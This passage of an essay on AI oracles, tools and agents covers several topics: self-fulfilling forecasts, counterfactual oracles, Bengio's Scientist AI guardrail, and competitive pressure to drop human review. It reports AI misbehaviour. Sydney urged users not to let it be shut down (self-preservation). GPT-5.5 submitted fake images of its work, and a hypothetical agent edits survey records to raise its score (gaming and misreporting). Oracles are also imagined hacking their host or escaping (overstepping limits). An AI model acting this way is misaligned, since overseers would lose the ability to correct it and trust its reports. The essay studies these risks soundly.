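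Maximising a score can also produce a false forecast. Suppose the true chance of some event is 0.3 plus half the published chance, so that only a forecast of 0.6 is accurate. The designers penalise the system by the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Publishing 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.24. Publishing 1 raises the true chance to 0.8 and gives an average penalty of only 0.20, so the system publishes 1 even though the event is not certain. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every scoring rule that normally rewards only honesty has cases where the sole accurate forecast is not the best-scoring one. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common. If the forecast's influence is limited, designers can make the error as small as they like for yes-or-no questions, but not for questions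 with three or more possible outcomes.

These results apply to a system that considers its own influence when it chooses a report, and ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce such a system. Oesterheld and colleagues found that if developers repeatedly refit a predictor to what happened after its previous forecast, it settles on or near an accurate forecast. In the bank example, a predictor that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.05, and one that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.98. Neither predictor chooses its forecast to influence people, but the bank can still fail. Both forecasts would be accurate, so choosing between them requires another criterion, such as a preference for solvent banks.

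### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) described in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, has no incentive to announce the run. Occasionally, at random, the oracle's answer stays hidden from everyone, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and then scores the answer. The rest of the time, the oracle scores zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

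The oracle is therefore scored only when no one reads its answer, so it does best by predicting what will happen in that case. If depositors stay calm when they hear no forecast, the best report is 0.05. A report of 0.98 would have an expected score of about −3.7. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result with a causal diagram in which the actual state of the world no longer influences the oracle's reward.

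The drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast stayed hidden, the companies earned fixed profits from 0 to 25. When it was public, a company earned 70 percent of its fixed profit plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not. For example, it forecast 6 for a company that would have earned 6 if the forecast had stayed hidden, but publishing the forecast raised the profit to 7.8. Only a public forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

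This can be an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can keep from coming true. For example, a forecast of how many people a flood will kill if nobody hears a warning is useful because people can then leave.

The design has other drawbacks. The automatic system must be able to check the answer, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if someone will test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. If one answer in a hundred stays hidden, the oracle learns nothing from the other 99. People also cannot respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer.

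The guarantee also assumes that the oracle optimizes only its score on the current question and can affect the world only through its answer. As the 2022 LessWrong post notes, a capable system might instead hack the computer it runs on. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors as a different remedy for self-fulfilling forecasts.

### Scientist AI

Armstrong and O'Rourke made the worst-case assumption that their oracle was a superintelligence that would escape if it stood to gain. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the nonprofit LawZero want to train a predictor that is very unlikely to develop preferences. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed the design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions. The system could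 help scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and assist research on building superintelligence more safely. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, it could make forecasts for an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence, much like the counterfactual oracle.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed a mathematical argument for the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement is true given the data and a prior. The prior gives every theory a starting probability, higher for simpler theories. That probability then rises or falls according to how well the theory predicted the data.

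Before training, a program labels the measurements, proofs and results of computations in the data as facts. It records almost everything else as something a particular source said on a particular date. The predictor then has to estimate separately whether what the source said is true.

Suppose a company's press release says that its new drug works. One in five such drugs does. A company would issue this press release 90 percent of the time if the drug worked and 60 percent of the time if it did not. The posterior probability that the drug works is

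0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27.

A system that imitates press releases would keep praising the drug. Similarly, a system that imitates text might learn to act afraid from someone writing that they are afraid to die, while Scientist AI should treat the statement as evidence about the writer.

Training must also not depend on how the predictor's answers affect the world. Developers use a fixed set of data and must not reward or select a version for what happens after people see its answers. They must not even choose the version whose forecasts proved most accurate in use, since that could favour versions that make events easier to predict. They can still add what happened after people saw the answers to a later predictor's training data, as ordinary observations.

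A separate program uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a harm the designers have specified, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Bengio and colleagues call this check a guardrail. For self-fulfilling forecasts, the program searches for values that would still be accurate after publication and selects one by explicit rules, such as taking the one with the least predicted harm. In the bank example, it would publish 0.05, provided the designers had counted a bank run as a harm.

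### How rare are dangerous predictors?

Training never reaches the posterior exactly, so it might produce a predictor whose errors happen to make the guardrail miss a serious danger. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

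The proof takes only a few lines, and its value depends on C and R being small. Nobody can currently calculate either of them.

The paper illustrates why R might be tiny with a hypothetical guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Causing severe harm might require the guardrail to approve 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 mistakes would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

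But a neural network's mistakes are often related. If one predictor in 100 generally failed to recognize gradual manipulation, it might approve all 10,000 messages, and R would be about one in 100. The theorem does not assume independence, and the authors present their figure only as an illustration. They also warn in an appendix that harmful errors can stop being rare if they coincide with kinds of error that are common at that level of training error.

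They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards dangerous predictors for being dangerous. This resembles the commenter's side of the 2022 dispute about gradient descent, and the theorem assumes it. Researchers could test the separate claim that R is small by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute that claim, but finding none would not prove it. The paper leaves such tests to future work and gives requirements for the program that marks the data, but no finished method.

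Someone who rejects the assumption about C can use a simpler argument. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the posterior, so it will be safe if the guardrail works well with the posterior's probabilities. The 2025 paper likewise claimed that Scientist AI becomes safer with more computing power, whereas current systems tend to become more prone to deception. But more computing power cannot correct the posterior, which will miss a hazard if the data contain too little evidence of it.

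Bengio and colleagues also answer several objections to their design, including that the predictor might not report something it has learned. They reply that a component called the Explainer has to propose intermediate claims in ordinary language, and the predictor assigns each a probability, so a misleading explanation should increase the training error. They accept that this may not reveal learned information that can't be expressed in words.

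Another objection is that most of the data outside mathematics and science consists of things people said, so the predictor may never learn what it means for a claim in those areas to be true. The paper replies that learning the underlying fact is efficient, because one fact can explain many people's statements. Yudkowsky's worry about categories applies here, since the predictor might instead learn another variable that explains the statements nearly as well. The paper treats its reply as an assumption to test, and suggests checking whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations.

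### Where human values come back in

Scientist AI responds directly to Yudkowsky's claim that an oracle needs goals to think. The system can search hard for a good explanation, but the search aims at a fixed target that no action in the world can change. Yudkowsky's fear of a hostile AI inside the model is harder to dismiss. The safety argument covers a predictor that gives too much weight to a hidden malicious agent, but only by counting it among the dangerous predictors, which should be rare. A simulated AI would have little room to manipulate a reader through a probability, but more through the explanations that can accompany it.

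The argument that an oracle must be as hard to build as a Friendly AI also does not apply to Scientist AI, because Scientist AI does not have to know which program always does the right thing. It can record contested moral claims as things people have said, and Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that it will converge on moral truth.

The guardrail still depends on human values, because its designers have to specify which outcomes count as harm. The paper calls this a very difficult question. It says that a definition able to withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", but that its own definition can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis of it. That is reasonable while the predictor works alone, since nothing is searching for gaps in the definition. It is less reassuring when the guardrail has to check a powerful agent whose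 search may find those gaps. Even without an agent, the guardrail would block the recipe for a fertiliser that poisons groundwater only if the definition of harm covered groundwater pollution.

The safety argument does not cover people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees "do not preclude" making it part of an agent, and they leave the safety of such agents to future work. A commenter on the 2022 post saw the same risk in oracles that Tallinn had seen in Karnofsky's tool. The operators could list possible actions, ask how well each would turn out, and carry out the best one. The predictor's answers could still be honest, but the combined system would choose actions for their effects.

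## Would people keep using tools once agents work better?

The owners of an honest predictor might have good reasons to build such a combined system, or to replace the predictor with an agent. This objection differs from Yudkowsky's because it applies even if someone can build a safe oracle or tool. The concern is that people will abandon it because agents get more done.

### Advice against robots

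Readers of *Dreams of Friendliness* made this argument in 2008. Tim Tyler wrote that an oracle affects the world only through advice, which people have to carry out, and people are slow. He thought its owners would probably be overrun by "a huge army of robots" built by someone with a different strategy. Another commenter, Kaj, made the same point about two competing corporations or nations.

Tyler, a reader, imagined the oracle "screaming to be let out of its box" as the robots advanced. Another reader objected that an oracle would not care about losing, but its owners would care, and they would ask it how to avoid defeat. The correct answer might be 300,000 lines of code for an agent. Even a question about harvesting grain could lead the oracle to design a robot and write its program. Banning questions that involve computers would prevent this, but the oracle could then discuss less and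 less of the world. One reader concluded that "a safe AI would be dangerous because it's safe", since its builders would have to hurry when they most needed to think.

Others doubted that people would give up control so readily. One pointed out that keeping humans in the loop is a common safety principle, and that planes have pilots as well as autopilots. Another argued that if researchers can't cooperate, Friendly AI is doomed too, and if they can, they could agree to build only oracles. The reply was that nobody knows in advance which researchers would have to agree.

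Competition threatens all careful builders, but oracle builders would depend more on cooperation. A Friendly AI that acts in the world might be able to stop a reckless rival by itself, while an oracle's owners would need the agreement between builders to last.

### The time a person takes

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* develops the objection at length. Its economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much faster a process gets when only part of it speeds up. If human review takes a fraction *h* of the time and the machine's share becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s) times faster. This speedup stays below 1/h however fast the machine gets. If review takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed.

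Take a decision that needs five seconds of computing and five seconds of review:

| Computing time | Total time with review | Speed-up so far | Further speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 10 s | 1× | 2× |
| 0.5 s | 5.5 s | 1.8× | 11× |
| 0.05 s | 5.05 s | 1.98× | 101× |

As an AI improves, its owner gains more by removing the human reviewer. Gwern thought owners would eventually accept an AI that was worse in other ways if it could work without a reviewer. His example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that waits for a person loses to firms that don't.

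The competitive pressure to remove human review depends on how much of the total time review takes. If a committee spends a month checking a drug that then needs ten years of trials, dropping the committee saves less than one percent of the time. Competition should therefore push people out of trading and air combat long before it pushes them out of drug approval.

Reviewers also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mainly picked among moves that their programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. Like the 2008 commenter, he used the example of airline pilots, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that most accidents now come from human error, so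 it is unclear whether the pilot makes a flight safer. That statistic is weak evidence, because it leaves out the accidents that pilots prevented.

Gwern's most revealing case is YouTube, which used to recommend videos with a system that predicted what a person would watch next. It replaced that system with one trained by reinforcement learning, which took account of how each recommendation affected what the person did later. The lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and explained, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The company gained from the system's ability to choose outputs for their effects on people, which is the same ability that makes an agent dangerous.

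He doubted that even Google Maps was a clear example of a tool. Google presumably tests versions of it on users to increase usage and advertising revenue, and its directions change the road traffic it then measures. He also wrote that drivers really want to arrive without having to drive.

### Choosing what to learn

Gwern thought agents would also be more intelligent than tools. A system can choose which part of its input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run. He thought a system that makes these choices well would learn more than one that takes whatever data it receives.

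Suppose an engineer wants to find an alloy's melting point to within one degree. It lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether the alloy melts at one temperature. If the engineer has to choose all the temperatures in advance, they need about a thousand tests. A program that chooses each temperature based on the previous result can test the midpoint, discard half the range and repeat. It needs only ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites similar theoretical results, where the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

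His practical example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because this exposed it to positions that were in none of the records. Programs trained only on human games can fail against strategies so bad that no person in the records tried them.

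Shane, who proposed the pure predictor in 2008, wrote that people might notice it would predict better if it collected its own data, and might modify it until it was no longer passive.

But many of the choices on Gwern's list affect only what happens inside the computer. AlphaGo's practice games changed only a simulated board, and a program can decide how long to work on a problem without steering the world. Skalse found this ambiguity in the word "optimizer". Gwern answers that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers, and that a system can do more with each layer it controls. Even if that's true, we still don't know how much of the gain comes from the layers outside the computer.

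A tool could also get some of the outside gains through people. It could print the next temperature and let a technician run the test, as Karnofsky proposed for data collection. Ten tests, each needing approval, are still far better than a thousand tests, and the engineer loses only time. A robot arm learning to grip is a harder case. Gwern points out that random movements almost never produce a successful grip, so the robot has to try something, learn from it and try again, perhaps many thousands of times. Nobody could approve each attempt, though some of the practice could happen in simulation.

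### Can an agent always match a tool?

Gwern also gives what he calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool. It can therefore match a tool's performance and exceed it when acting helps. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when that is.

The mathematics is sound, because the best option in a larger set can't score lower than the best option in a smaller set it contains. But the score measures whatever the system maximises, which may not match what people need. For example, a medical AI might be scored on patients' reported satisfaction. As a tool, it can give clear advice (70 points) or vague advice (50 points). As an agent, it can also edit the survey records instead of giving advice (100 points). The agent then scores 30 points more than the tool, but its patients get no advice.

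The proof is about capability and implies nothing about safety. An agent that can stay passive will do so only when passivity scores best, but the people who wanted a tool wanted the harmful options removed.

The proof also doesn't settle which kind of system people will build first. Gwern accepts that agents are harder to implement and can need much more computing power to train. He also lists a dissenting work, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

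### Stopping the launch

By 2012, some people had told Karnofsky that developers would choose agents to gain power quickly and outrun other teams. He replied that this was a poor reason to work on Friendliness theory, because someone who unleashes an agent to win a race is already ignoring conventional wisdom about safety. That person would probably ignore the theory too, since using it would slow the project down. He thought the appropriate remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

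This argument is stronger as an objection to the Singularity Institute's research plan than as a defense of tools. If it is right, safe tools would not win on their own merits, and someone would have to restrain their competitors. The argument also treats "shortsighted greed" as the cause of the race, whereas the worried reader in 2008 had described careful people who hurry because they fear someone worse. Such developers might well use a theory of Friendliness if it were ready in time.

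Karnofsky's remedy also requires a launch that people can recognise. A ban is easier to enforce against one dramatic decision than against a series of ordinary products that each do a little more without the user's approval.

### The forecasts and the record

In the same essay, Karnofsky wrote that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI [artificial general intelligence] will work". He reasoned that practically all software could run as a tool, and that such software kept becoming intelligent in new fields.

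Eleven years later, in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, Ben West (2023) asked Effective Altruism Forum readers to judge how the predictions had turned out. JP Addison thought both sides were "fairly wrong", because AI had become more general than Karnofsky's side would have predicted but was still "extremely non-agentic". This surprised Addison, who had expected so much generality to require agency. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could pass a law school admission test, but evaluators had to guide it through simple tasks that involved acting.

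A commenter called Habryka disagreed, because the models were predicting humans, who are agents. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to persuade users not to let anyone shut it down. Gwern had thought the danger of agent-like behaviour inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an earlier text predictor, imitated agents. In 2021 he judged that his case against tools still stood.

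In West's thread, Daniel Kokotajlo said he would count himself very wrong if, five years later, the leading systems were still "basically autocomplete" and could not take long series of actions on their own. He made an exception for the case where this was because people had agreed to hold agents back.

These were reasonable views of chatbots that knew a great deal and did very little. Agents have since improved quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional at least 11.5 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files. It succeeded if human evaluators judged that its work met the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best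 agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1 percent, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). A newer version designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

These agents started out as predictors. Developers first train a model to predict text, then apply reinforcement learning, in which people or programs score its attempts at tasks. Separate software lets the model act by carrying out commands in its output, such as opening a file or running a program. The software then adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again to get the next step. This software is much like the short "master" program that Tallinn feared someone would wrap around a tool.

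The added software accounts for part of the progress. According to 新智元, the software around Fable 5 included a second AI that played a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent them back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models.

Karnofsky was right that developers could separate calculating from acting, since much of the acting happens in software outside the model, but Gwern was right that they would not want to. Reinforcement learning also makes the separation less clean than in Karnofsky's sketch. It changes the model itself, so removing the software afterwards does not bring back the original predictor.

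On a freelance project, the client still accepts or rejects the finished work, but nobody approves the individual steps. This final review takes little time compared with the project, so by Amdahl's law the client would save little time by skipping it. The client can also miss faults this way. The same Chinese report describes a task in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its 3D model, and evaluators could detect this only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry.

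Agents are still unreliable at much professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Developers have still put great effort into making models act as agents, as the competition argument predicted.

The record is much weaker evidence that a capable system has to be an agent. The chatbots of 2023 count somewhat against that, since they showed broad ability with little agency. A fair test would compare an agent with a predictor such as Scientist AI, built with similar data and computing power, but the freelance projects compare agents only with one another and with people. They also can't show whether customers prefer agents because agents save time or because acting has made agents more intelligent. Requiring human approval would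 make AI slower if the advantage is mostly time, but if it is mostly intelligence, restricting AI to tools would also mean worse answers, and governments would find the restriction harder to defend.
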